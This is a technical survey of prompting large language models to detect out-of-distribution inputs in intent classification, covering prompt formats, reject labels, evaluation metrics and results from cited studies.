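# Large language models as zero-shot detectors of out-of-distribution inputs: prompts, confidence scores and the reliability of the labels

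## What it means for an input to fall outside the known classes

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the categories that a classifier handles. For most of its history, the task required a trained classifier and labelled examples. A large language model can attempt it zero-shot, using only a task description and the names of the categories. A developer lists the categories in a prompt, adds the input and asks whether it fits any of them.

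A bank's chat assistant might support 40 kinds of request, such as making a transfer, reporting a lost card or checking a balance. If a customer asks for a loan to buy a boat, that request falls outside all 40. A plain classifier trained on those categories cannot decline, so it assigns the request to the closest one, and the customer gets an answer about something else. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, regard such requests as inevitable, because few users know exactly what an assistant supports.

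The 40 supported requests are the known classes, and K is the number of known classes. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of them and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none. Chatbot researchers usually call OOD inputs "out-of-scope" and the classes "intents".

The word "distribution" comes from work on trained classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether one can detect that a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with naming the task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, later defined the term formally. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where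 the reference distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars, for example, are OOD relative to a dataset of animals. A zero-shot detector has no training set in this sense, so the list of class names serves that role. The boat loan is OOD because the bank's list leaves it out, even though the language model almost certainly processed text about boat loans in training.

The boundary of the known classes is often a matter of judgement. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, released BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer queries under 77 banking intents, some of which partly overlap. One intent covers top-ups that failed, and another covers top-ups that went through and then reverted. If a bank supported only the first, two careful annotators could disagree about whether a complaint of the second kind is OOD. Larson and colleagues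 ran into the same difficulty when they built CLINC150, which has 150 intents in 10 domains and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. They asked crowd workers for queries outside the supported intents, but only about 69% of the queries they received were. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still tests on both datasets.

### New classes and new wording

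A request for a boat loan differs from the supported requests in what the customer wants. A request for an ordinary transfer written in slang, with three typing errors, is also unusual, but it still belongs to one of the known classes.

In the literature, semantic shift means that a class appears that the detector does not know. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that does not alter the relation between inputs and labels. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent and illustrates them with a vision system. Encountering a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no class for bicycles, while driving at night is a covariate shift because the objects are familiar and only the light has changed.

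Most researchers count only semantic shift as OOD. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that people generally want a classifier to cope with new styles and conditions, and to abstain only when no label would be right. For example, it should still label a blurry picture of a dog as a dog. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may prefer to reject anything that departs from the training data.

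Evidence from text mostly supports the convention, though not on every task. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was right on 93.8% of reviews from the collection it was trained on, 92.0% of longer film reviews from another collection, and 94.4% of business reviews. A detector that rejected the reviews from the other sources as unfamiliar would have thrown away good answers. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a change of source cut accuracy from 90.1% to as low as 67.5%, so a warning would have been useful.

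The same experiments showed that detectors differ in which shift they pick up. Arora and colleagues compared the classifier's own confidence with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. They scored both by AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 50. On news articles from unseen topics, confidence scored 78.9 and perplexity 60.2. With short film reviews as ID and longer ones as OOD, confidence scored 66.2 and perplexity 97.9. A detector that relies on unfamiliar wording will therefore tend to flag the slangy transfer and may well miss the politely phrased boat loan.

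When a zero-shot prompt contains just the class names, only the semantic definition applies. The prompt has no sample of past wording, so there is no baseline for measuring a shift in wording.

### Near and far

Some OOD inputs are much easier to reject than others. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) groups OOD inputs by domain. Near-OOD inputs come from the same domain as the known classes but belong to a different class, while far-OOD inputs come from another domain. In the paper's near-OOD example, the known classes concern transfers and the user asks what is in their bank accounts. In its far-OOD example, the task is to label sentiment and the input asks who was the first American in space. For the bank in the opening case, the boat loan is near-OOD and a request for a soup recipe is far-OOD.

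In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of a widely used image benchmark, near-OOD sets have only semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style or domain. A detector can use either difference to flag far-OOD inputs, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can tell one banking request from another. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, use a finer scale for intents, with four grades: unseen classes from the same broad category, unseen classes from other categories in the dataset, queries from a different dataset, and strings of random letters.

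Readers should check how each benchmark assigns labels such as "near". ImageNet has 1,000 varied categories, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues found no clear way to sort OOD sets for it by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did. "Near" in their benchmark therefore means "hard for existing detectors", and the lower scores on near-OOD images provide no new evidence about similarity.

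Near-OOD inputs are the main concern for an assistant with real users. Arora and colleagues point out that people rarely submit inputs meant for an entirely different task, since they usually know what the system is for. Their unsupported requests are more like the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150, such as a request to create a contact labelled "mom", which sounds like an ordinary request to an assistant but matches no supported intent.

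### A decision, a label or a score

A detector can first decide whether an input belongs to the known classes and, if it does, pick the class in a second step. It can also make a single choice among K+1 labels, which are the K known classes plus a reject label such as "none" or "out of scope". Or it can compute an OOD score S(x) for each input x and reject the input whenever S(x) reaches a threshold λ.

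Larson and colleagues tried all of these on CLINC150 with BERT, a pretrained text encoder that they fine-tuned (trained further) on their own data. With a 151st label and 100 out-of-scope training examples, BERT detected 40.3% of the out-of-scope queries. With a threshold on its confidence, it detected 52.3%. A separate yes-or-no stage, trained on 250 out-of-scope examples and a reduced sample of in-scope ones, detected 46.5%, while the 151-label version detected 59.2% with 250 out-of-scope examples. Accuracy on the supported intents stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The models date from 2019 and the absolute numbers are out of date, but the results show that a classifier can be very accurate on its known classes and still accept about half of the inputs it should refuse.

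These forms can be combined. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) train a classifier with K+1 labels and then apply a threshold, T. The system returns the most probable known class if its probability is at least T, and otherwise rejects the input. They choose T using only ID examples, so developers do not have to collect OOD ones.

A score carries more information than the other two forms. A user can turn a score into a decision by choosing a threshold, and can change the threshold later if customers complain. A user who receives only the decision, or hard label, cannot recover the score from it.

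### Scores from trained classifiers

A neural classifier produces one raw number per known class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁ to f_K into probabilities by computing exp(fᵢ) for each class and dividing by the sum over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed taking the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, and treating inputs with a low value as OOD. The method worked well with 40 news subjects as known classes and 12 others as OOD, reaching an AUROC of 95, but it reached only 75 on a similar split of newsgroup posts. The maximum softmax probability is misleading if read literally as confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

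One problem with softmax probabilities is that they depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, even though large logits overall are a sign of a familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore use the energy score, which in its simplest form is E(x) = −log Σ exp(fᵢ), and treat inputs with high energy as OOD. In one of their examples, an ID image and an OOD image had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six OOD image sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, energy reduced the average share of OOD images that the detector accepted from 51% to 33%. The advantage was less general in the larger comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues on ImageNet, where energy beat maximum softmax probability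 on far-OOD images (AUROC 89.5 against 85.2) but tied with it on near-OOD ones (75.9 against 76.0).

### Measuring a detector

Suppose the bank tests a detector on 500 messages, 100 OOD and 400 ID, and sorts them into four bands by OOD score. The counts below are invented. The three columns on the right show the result if the bank rejects every message in that band and the bands above it.

| OOD score | OOD messages | ID messages | OOD recall | False rejection rate | Precision |
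|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 15 | 80 | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| 0.00 to 0.25 | 5 | 280 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

OOD recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects, which is 80 out of 100 at a threshold of 0.50. The false rejection rate is the share of ID inputs that it rejects, here 40 out of 400. Precision is the share of rejections that are correct, here 80 out of 120. Larson and colleagues put recall first because accepting an out-of-scope query gives the user a completely wrong response, while a wrong rejection only leads to a request to rephrase. A bank that sends every rejected message to a paid agent might weigh the two errors differently.

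Precision also depends on how common OOD messages are. If they made up 2% of traffic instead of 20%, the same detector at the same threshold would reject 16 OOD messages and 98 ID messages in every thousand, and its precision would fall from 67% to 14%. Recall and the false rejection rate would not change.

Three other measures summarise the score itself. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD message gets a higher OOD score than a random ID message, with ties counting half. For the table it is 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect (some papers multiply by 100). AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall and is about 0.66 here. Guessing would score 0.20, the share of OOD messages in the test, so an AUPR is hard to interpret without that baseline. FPR at 95% recall is the false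 rejection rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 30% here.

These definitions treat OOD, the class the detector is trying to find, as positive. Zhang, Yang and colleagues and Arora and colleagues do the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues and Liu, Zhan and colleagues treat ID as positive, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUPR both ways. AUROC is the same under either convention if the score is flipped along with the labels. AUPR and FPR at 95% recall change, so they can't be compared between papers that use different conventions. With ID as positive, AUPR for the same table rises to 0.96, against a baseline of 0.80. FPR at 95% recall becomes the share of OOD messages the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID messages, which is 40% instead of 30%.

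A detector that returns only hard labels gives one row of such a table. It has a single OOD recall and a single false rejection rate, so we can't compute the area under a curve unless someone obtains a score from the detector another way.

### Three jobs for a language model

Papers that combine language models with OOD detection use the models for quite different tasks, and results for one task do not transfer to another.

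In the first, the language model supplies names for possible unknown classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. They ask a language model for categories that look like the known ones; for "horse", it might suggest "zebra". CLIP then compares each image with both the known and the imagined names. The score is the highest softmax value among the known names minus a quarter of the highest among the imagined ones, and a low score means OOD. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the method wrongly accepted an average of 0.21% of far-OOD images across four ID datasets, compared with 2.68% for a method that uses only the known names. Work on CLIP is also called "zero-shot OOD detection", which can be confusing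 because the language model here does not process the input being tested.

Other researchers detect OOD inputs from a language model's internal representations or the probabilities it assigns to text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues took LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and measured how far a sentence's internal representation lies from those of ID examples. Without fine-tuning, this distance gave an AUROC of at least 0.99 on far-OOD text at every model size. On near-OOD banking intents it gave 0.89 for the smallest model and 0.96 for the largest. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, instead divide the probability that a pretrained model assigns to a text by the probability that its fine-tuned version assigns. The pretrained model represents language in general, so a high ratio suggests that the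 text comes from outside the specialised domain. With newsgroup posts as ID and film-review sentences as OOD, the ratio from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored an AUROC of 1.000. Plain likelihood scored 0.008, ranking nearly every ID-OOD pair the wrong way round. Both methods need ID examples, either to measure distances from or to fine-tune on, and neither shows how the model would answer if asked directly.

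The language model can also classify the input directly, as in the opening example. It receives the class names and the message, in a prompt that can range from a yes-or-no question to a full list of classes with a reject label, and writes its decision as text. Rashwan and colleagues treat prompted language models as a separate family of intent detectors, one that needs no OOD training data and performs strongly but costs more and responds more slowly than a small classifier. The output is normally a hard label. A developer who wants an adjustable threshold also needs a number, which can be obtained by, for instance, asking the model to state its confidence. Whether that number tracks the model's accuracy has to be tested separately.

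## Ways of asking a language model to accept or reject an input

A developer can ask a language model to accept or reject an input in several ways, and the model may accept an input when asked one way and reject it when asked another. The table lists five of these ways. The last column shows which answers count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and any other valid answer counts as in-distribution (ID).

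| Form | What the model receives with the input | What it returns | OOD if the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class list with a reject label | The names of all K classes | One class name or the reject label | The reject label |
| Direct question | The class names, or examples of ID inputs | Yes (an outlier) or no | Yes |
| Fallback tool | One tool per class, plus a tool named "fallback" | A call to one tool | A call to "fallback" |
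| Shortlist | The k classes most similar to the input, plus a reject option | One of the k classes or the reject option | The reject option |
| Check of one class | A single class proposed by a smaller classifier | Yes (it belongs) or no | No |

### Choosing from the whole list

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, gave ChatGPT a plain list of the supported intents, told it to act as an out-of-domain intent detector, and asked for a reply in the form "Intent: XX" or "Intent: unknown". Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Graph Out-of-Distribution Detection with LLMs*, wrote a similar short prompt for sorting documents such as scientific papers. They told the model to identify the document's main focus, match it to one of the listed categories, and answer "none" if none fit.

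Reducing the K+1 possible answers to accept or reject hides errors in which the model confuses one known class with another. If a customer reports a lost card and the model answers "check a balance", it has correctly accepted an ID message, but the customer gets the wrong reply. Neither OOD recall nor the false rejection rate counts this mistake, so a developer who also uses the class name has to measure accuracy on the known classes separately.

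The wording of the question can also affect whether a model rejects an input. A model asked "Which class fits best?" can always name one, even for the boat loan, because some class is always the closest, while "Does any class fit?" lets it answer no. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026), which tests models that choose among options supplied with each request, mixes the two. Its question for news articles is which topic "best describes" the article, while its reject option is that none of the topics "correctly describes" it. A model therefore has to find the closest topic and then judge whether it fits well enough.

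The fallback tool gives the model the same choice in a different format. In tool calling, a developer gives the model a set of functions, each with a name and a description, and the model responds by calling one. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) defined one tool per intent, with an empty description in the zero-shot version, and added a tool named "fallback". The model had to call one of these tools, and the name of the tool it chose was the label, so no function had to run.

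### Shortlists and single checks

To shorten the prompt, Sali and Toraman also tried offering the model only the five tools closest to the message, plus the fallback. They found these tools by comparing the message's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) with each tool's.

With a shortlist of five, rejecting an input means that it fits none of those five classes, but the developer wants to know whether it fits none of the full 40. These differ whenever the search misses the right class. In *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, a word-matching search over CLINC150 put the right intent on a two-item shortlist for 269 of 300 supported queries. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, rejected 6.3% of those 269 queries and 71% of the other 31. Rejecting the 31 is correct given the options shown, and the benchmark scores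 it as a success, but the customer is refused a supported request. Across both groups, the model wrongly refused about 39 of the 300 queries, or 13%, roughly twice the 6.3% rate for queries with the right intent on the list. A ten-item shortlist missed the right intent for only five queries, so the gap between the two rates nearly closed.

A narrower prompt asks about only one class. In the hybrid method that Sali and Toraman propose, a small trained classifier picks the most likely known intent. GPT-4o then receives that intent's name with up to 45 sample messages and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the new message belongs. The method is not zero-shot, because it needs labelled data both to train the classifier and to fill the prompt. Even if GPT-4o always answered correctly, the method would label an ID message as OOD whenever the classifier picked the wrong intent. For example, if the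 classifier proposes "check a balance" for an ID message about a lost card, the correct answer is "no", and the system labels the message as OOD.

One variant of the check adds sample messages from the classifier's second- and third-ranked intents to the prompt, under the heading "out-of-scope". These messages belong to known intents, so "out-of-scope" here means outside the proposed intent. In chatbot research, the term usually means outside every known intent.

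### Asking directly whether an input is an outlier

In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) compared a direct question with a class choice. For the direct question, they showed the model several messages marked "inlier" and asked whether a new message was "an outlier that differs in its intent". For the class choice, they showed the same kind of messages labelled with their class names, asked which class the new message belonged to, and added "If unsure, answer unknown."

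Both prompts contained the five known-class examples most similar to the new message. Grote and colleagues call the prompts zero-shot because they include no examples of unknown classes, but a stricter definition allows class names but no examples. A strictly zero-shot version of the direct question would replace the examples with the list of classes. The direct question doesn't return a class, so a system that needs one has to send a second prompt for each message it accepts.

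### One message, three answers

Suppose a customer of the bank writes, "The cash machine in Lisbon swallowed my card." The bank's 40 classes include "report a lost card", but none mentions cash machines. The answers below are invented, but each is defensible.

When the prompt includes the class list, the model compares the message with the 40 class names, picks "report a lost card" as close enough, and labels the message in-distribution (ID).

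In the single-class check, the small classifier proposes "report a lost card". The language model outputs "no" because the customer knows exactly where the card is, so the input is labeled OOD.

One way is to ask the model directly whether the message is an outlier among the requests the bank supports. The model could answer "no" (ID) because banks deal with card trouble every day, or "yes" (OOD) because none of the listed requests involves a cash machine.

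The forms give different results because they test different propositions. An input is OOD if it belongs to none of the K classes, so answering "none" means denying all K, and a single apparent match is enough to rule out that answer. Suppose there are 40 classes and a model has a 1% chance of seeing a false match between an OOD message and any given class, independently for each class. It would correctly deny all 40 with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, and would accept the other third of OOD messages. Real models do not check classes one by one with independent errors, but the arithmetic shows how small errors can add up over a long list.

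A shortlist of five would let through more than the 5% of OOD messages that the same arithmetic predicts, because the search keeps the classes that are easiest to confuse with the message. In the zero-shot tests by Sali and Toraman, GPT-4o's OOD recall was lower with the shortlist than with the full list on all six datasets. When the model checks only one class and rejects it, the system treats the message as if the model had rejected all 40.

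Asking a model directly whether an input is an outlier need not involve any of these denials, because the question leaves open what the input should be compared with. A message can be an outlier in topic, wording, length or intent. Grote and colleagues narrowed the question by adding "that differs in its intent", but the model still had to judge how large a difference makes an outlier, and it saw only five examples of normal messages.

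In tests by Grote and colleagues, the direct question gave higher recall and the class choice gave higher precision. They suggest that naming outliers makes a model more likely to predict them and leads it to search for differences. That is plausible, but the two prompts differ in more than one respect, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. With the direct question, the model chooses between two answers and rejects outliers. With the class choice, it chooses among many answers and rejects any input it is unsure about.

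### Outside the classes, or merely unsure

A model can be unsure how to classify a message that is clearly ID. Suppose the bank has one class for failed transfers and another for failed card payments, and a customer writes only, "It didn't go through." The message almost certainly belongs to one of the two, but nobody could tell which. The boat loan is the opposite case, because it clearly fits none of the classes and the right answer is a confident "none".

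With the instruction "if unsure, answer unknown", the ambiguous message gets the reject label. Read literally, the instruction does not cover the boat loan message, which clearly fits no class. Models presumably answer "unknown" there too, so the bank cannot use the label to tell the two messages apart. The customers need different replies, because the first should get a short question about what failed and the second should be told that the bank's assistant does not handle loans.

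The reject label can be ambiguous even when the instruction is clear. Wang, He and colleagues ask for "unknown" when a message falls outside the supported intents, but people also say "unknown" when they do not know the answer. "None of these" is harder to misread. A developer can also offer two labels, "none of these" and "cannot tell". Someone who needs a binary label must then decide how to count "cannot tell", but can make that choice in code, change it later, and report the results both ways.

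Xu and colleagues deliberately merge the two in a second, longer prompt. They first define a document as OOD if it belongs to none of the listed categories. After the list, they add that if the model is uncertain whether the document "significantly aligns" with any category, it should assume that the document does not.

This rule raises the standard from belonging to a category to aligning with it significantly, so a paper that only just belongs may now be rejected. It also makes rejection the default in doubtful cases. The effect resembles that of a stricter threshold on a score, but the developer has no number to adjust and cannot tell how much doubt will lead to a rejection.

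The word "any" is also ambiguous, because a model could apply the rule to each category separately or to the list as a whole. The two readings give different results when a paper definitely belongs to one of two listed categories but is equally likely to belong to either. The paper is ID, but a model that applies the rule to each category separately would reject it because neither category is certain, while one that applies the rule to the whole list would accept it.

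Whether doubt should count as rejection depends on how the model's answer will be used. Xu and colleagues use the model to screen documents before people label them. They have many unlabelled documents and a small annotation budget, so losing a good document matters little, while passing on an OOD one wastes an annotator's time. At the bank, every wrong rejection affects a customer whose request is supported.

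Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini rejected far more medical papers with the long prompt than with the short one. The rule for doubtful cases may explain much of the difference, but the long prompt also opens with a different role, defines OOD, and includes requests for an explanation and a confidence score. Wording still matters for more recent models. In *Reject or Not?* (2025), a benchmark of requests to smart-home voice assistants, the best models did about 10 percentage points worse on the hard subsets with a generic prompt than with an optimised one.

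Longer prompts can also contain conflicting instructions. In the version of their tool prompt that includes examples, Sali and Toraman tell the model to use the fallback if a message "does not clearly match any tool", and later to use it "only when no other tool is applicable". The message about the swallowed card does not clearly match "report a lost card", so it is OOD under the first instruction, but that tool is arguably applicable, which would make the message ID under the second.

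### What a class name leaves out

The swallowed card is hard to label because the name "report a lost card" does not make clear whether the class covers it. The bank may have meant the class for any customer who no longer has their card, or only for those who need it blocked because a stranger might find it. A class name identifies typical inputs fairly well, but OOD detection depends on borderline ones, for which the name provides little information.

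Some toy examples in Sali and Toraman's prompt show that tool names can leave out information needed to classify an input. The available tools include "credit_card_cancellation" and "lost_or_stolen_card". "I want to cancel my credit card" goes to the first, while "I want to cancel my miles&fly card" goes to the fallback. The names don't explain this difference, since an airline-miles card may well be a credit card. Sali and Toraman also observe that misleading label names and examples that would fit another intent significantly affect results, and they suspect that such problems caused the low scores on BANKING77.

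A description can set the boundary of a class by stating what the class includes and excludes, such as "The customer no longer has their card, whether it was lost, stolen or kept by a machine. Does not cover damaged cards." However, it has to add information beyond the class name. For CLINC150, *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* generated descriptions automatically by putting "An utterance with an intent related to" in front of each intent's name. These descriptions repeat the name, and "related to", if anything, makes the class wider.

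A clear description of an option may not make up for a misleading name. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on typed decision models, which return a probability for each option on a supplied list. The researchers took 1,200 yes-or-no questions with written definitions of both options and swapped the definitions, so that "yes" now meant what "no" had meant. A model that follows the definitions would answer with the opposite word, leaving its decision unchanged. Laya, one of the models, reversed its decision on 76.9% of the questions, but on only 6.5% when the options were named 0 and 1. For Jev, another of the models, the figures were 32.5% and 2.1%.

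These are specialised decision models, and a large chat model may follow definitions more closely. The result still favours renaming a misleading class over correcting it in the description. It is also relevant to yes-or-no prompts, where "yes" means OOD if the question is whether the input is an outlier, and ID if the question is whether it belongs to a particular class. A developer who reuses one prompt for the other purpose should reword the question so that "yes" keeps its natural meaning.

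Replacing names with neutral codes does not always help and can lower performance. On questions with three or more options, Sun and colleagues found that using letters as names cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%, even though the definitions stayed the same. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* similarly reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rejected fewer inputs with a missing class when codes replaced the names, although that test used only about 20 texts per task. Names evidently carry useful information, so the safest choice is to use a name and a description that agree.

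### Answers outside the permitted list

A language model that writes free text can give an answer that is not among the options. Wang, He and colleagues tested ChatGPT on CLINC150 with all 150 intents and the dataset's own out-of-scope queries. In about 8.49% of cases, it made up a new intent instead of returning a listed one or "unknown". The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, so this rate is weak evidence about current systems. Still, any program that reads free-text answers needs a rule for such cases.

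How a study scores labels that are not on the list affects its results. An invented label such as "boat loan request" suggests that the model did not match the input to any listed class, which is a reason to count it as a rejection. Wang, He and colleagues treat such answers as failures of the task, although elsewhere they list ChatGPT's ability to name the intent of an OOD message as a strength. Researchers can also prompt the model again or map the answer to the most similar listed class, but mapping turns a possible rejection into an acceptance.

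Dropping invalid answers from the results is risky because they do not occur at random. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to output only the exact key of one option, and treated an answer as invalid unless it was such a key, either bare or as a quoted string. When the task was to name the emotion in a text, 1.8% of answers were invalid if the right emotion was on the list and 7.2% if it was missing, which is when the model should have rejected. The benchmark counts invalid answers as neither rejections nor acceptances, which gives a recall of 34.9% for missing emotions. Counting them as rejections would raise recall to 42.1% and the false rejection rate from 20.5% to 22.3%.

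A program can also misread a valid answer. If it searches the text for the word "none", it will reject a message for which the model wrote, "Report a lost card, since none of the other classes concerns cards." This is a risk when the prompt asks for an explanation, as the long prompt of Xu and colleagues does. Grote and colleagues request JSON, a text format with named fields, with the reasoning in one field and the label in another, so the program reads only the label. The format alone does not stop the model from writing an unlisted class in the label field.

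Constrained output ensures that a language model returns only permitted labels. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software can set that probability to zero for any token that would lead away from the permitted labels. Forced tool calls serve the same purpose by making the model choose a tool instead of writing a reply, and Sali and Toraman adopted them to eliminate formatting problems. Typed decision models score only the listed options, which is why Sun and colleagues recorded no invalid answers in any condition, including those where Laya reversed most of its decisions.

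A valid format is therefore no evidence that the label is right. Constraints can even hide a problem, because a model that would have written "card kept by machine" can only output "report a lost card" or "fallback", and the log will not record that it would otherwise have given a different answer. The permitted list must also contain the reject label. Without it, the model has to assign the boat loan to one of the 40 classes, as a plain classifier would.

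## Willingness to reject and ability to tell inputs apart

A detector can have high OOD recall because it is good at telling OOD inputs from ID ones, or because it rejects a large share of all inputs. A model that answered "none" to every message would have a recall of 100% but help no customers. A developer therefore also needs the false rejection rate.

Even large differences in recall are hard to interpret without knowing how often the models also reject in-distribution inputs. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) gave four models the text of 2,909 documents that belonged to none of 16 categories, such as letter, invoice and memo, and offered "none of the above" as a 17th option. Recall ranged from 3% for Llama 4 Maverick with bare category names to 64% for Qwen 3 32B with dictionary definitions. All four models rejected most often with the dictionary definitions. Larson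 and Leach did not run these prompts on documents from the 16 categories, and they point out that the definitions may have helped the models recognise OOD documents or may only have made them more willing to reject.

Llama 4 Maverick's low recall probably has little to do with how well it classifies documents. With definitions written for the collection and no reject option, it classified 74% of ID documents correctly, compared with 64% for Qwen 3 32B. When Larson and Leach added the reject option to the same prompt, Maverick rejected 7% of the OOD documents and Qwen rejected 51%. This suggests that the models differ in their willingness to reject, but only false rejection rates could confirm it.

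### Separating the two

A model is more willing to reject if its OOD recall and false rejection rate are both higher. It is better at telling inputs apart if its recall is higher at the same false rejection rate, or if its false rejection rate is lower at the same recall. "Willingness" here describes only a pattern in the outputs, not a motive.

Often a new prompt raises R and F by different amounts, and the model may have changed in both respects. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, offers a way to separate them. It assumes that each input provides some amount of evidence for being OOD, and that the detector rejects the input when this evidence passes a cut-off. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the theory to language models that must decide whether to act. With rejection as the action, their two formulas become:

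d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(R) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater willingness to reject. For example, a model with R = 84% and F = 16% has d′ = 2 and c = 0. If only its willingness increased, it might move to R = 93% and F = 31%, where d′ is still 2 but c is −0.5. The formulas assume that the evidence for OOD inputs and for ID inputs follows two normal curves of equal width, so they are an approximation.

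Both kinds of difference appear in *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, where a model should reject an input if the right option is missing. With encyclopaedia entries and 13 options, the decision model Laya rejected 85% of inputs when the right option was missing (R) and 29% when it was present (F). Its competitor Jev had R = 82% and F = 2%, so it was better at telling the inputs apart, with nearly the same R and a much lower F. In an exploratory test with 109 questions sorted by type of answer, Laya had R = 97% and F = 70%, and Jev had R = 25% and F = 0%. The models differed mainly in willingness to reject in this test, since Laya rejected most inputs whether or not the right option was present, and Jev accepted most of them.

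### AUROC for hard labels

With hard labels, a detector has only two ranks for AUROC to compare, "reject" and "accept". Given a random OOD input and a random ID input, it gets the order right if it rejects the first and accepts the second, which happens with probability R(1 − F). It produces a tie if it rejects both or accepts both, with probability RF + (1 − R)(1 − F). Ties count half, so:

AUROC = R(1 − F) + ½ [RF + (1 − R)(1 − F)] = (R + 1 − F) / 2

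Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects (R) and the share of ID inputs that it accepts (1 − F). It depends only on R − F, so very different detectors can have the same value. Dong and colleagues give an example from When2Call, a benchmark on when a model should call a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, and Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The scores don't show that Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

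A hard-label AUROC can also understate how well a model could do with a better cut-off. In the test with 109 questions, the formula gives 0.64 for Laya and 0.62 for Jev. Ranking the inputs by the probability each model returned for the reject option gave AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.85. Both models could tell the inputs apart fairly well, but Laya's cut-off was too low and Jev's was too high.

A model that rejects nothing has R = F = 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, and a model that rejects everything also has an AUROC of 0.5. In both cases the labels carry no information, but the model might have told the inputs apart if it had been more or less willing to reject.

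### A prompt test with scientific papers

In March 2025, while working on training a smaller detector, Xu and colleagues compared their short prompt with the long one, which tells the model to reject when in doubt. They ran three models on 200 randomly chosen papers from each of two collections, Cora (computer science) and PubMed (medicine).

Xu and colleagues report the AUROC and the share of papers that each model rejected, which are enough to recover the number of correct and wrong rejections. On Cora, 112 papers were OOD and 88 were ID. GPT-4o mini with the short prompt rejected 56% of the 200 papers, or 112, and its AUROC was 0.7159. Theształ difference between the share of OOD papers rejected (R) and the share of ID papers rejected (F) is therefore R − F = 2 × 0.7159 − 1 = 0.4318. If a is the number of OOD papers it rejected, then a/112 − (112 − a)/88 = 0.4318, which gives a = 84. The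 other 28 rejections were wrong. The same calculation gives whole numbers in all 12 cases, and the counts reproduce the paper's AUPR values to within 0.0001.

| Collection | Model | Short prompt: OOD and ID papers rejected | AUROC | Long prompt: OOD and ID papers rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (112 OOD, 88 ID) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 and 1 | 0.51 | 28 and 6 | 0.59 |
| Cora | GPT-4o mini | 84 and 28 | 0.72 | 81 and 22 | 0.74 |
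| Cora | DeepSeek-V3 | 38 and 9 | 0.62 | 97 and 43 | 0.69 |
| PubMed (84 OOD, 116 ID) | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 5 and 1 | 0.53 |
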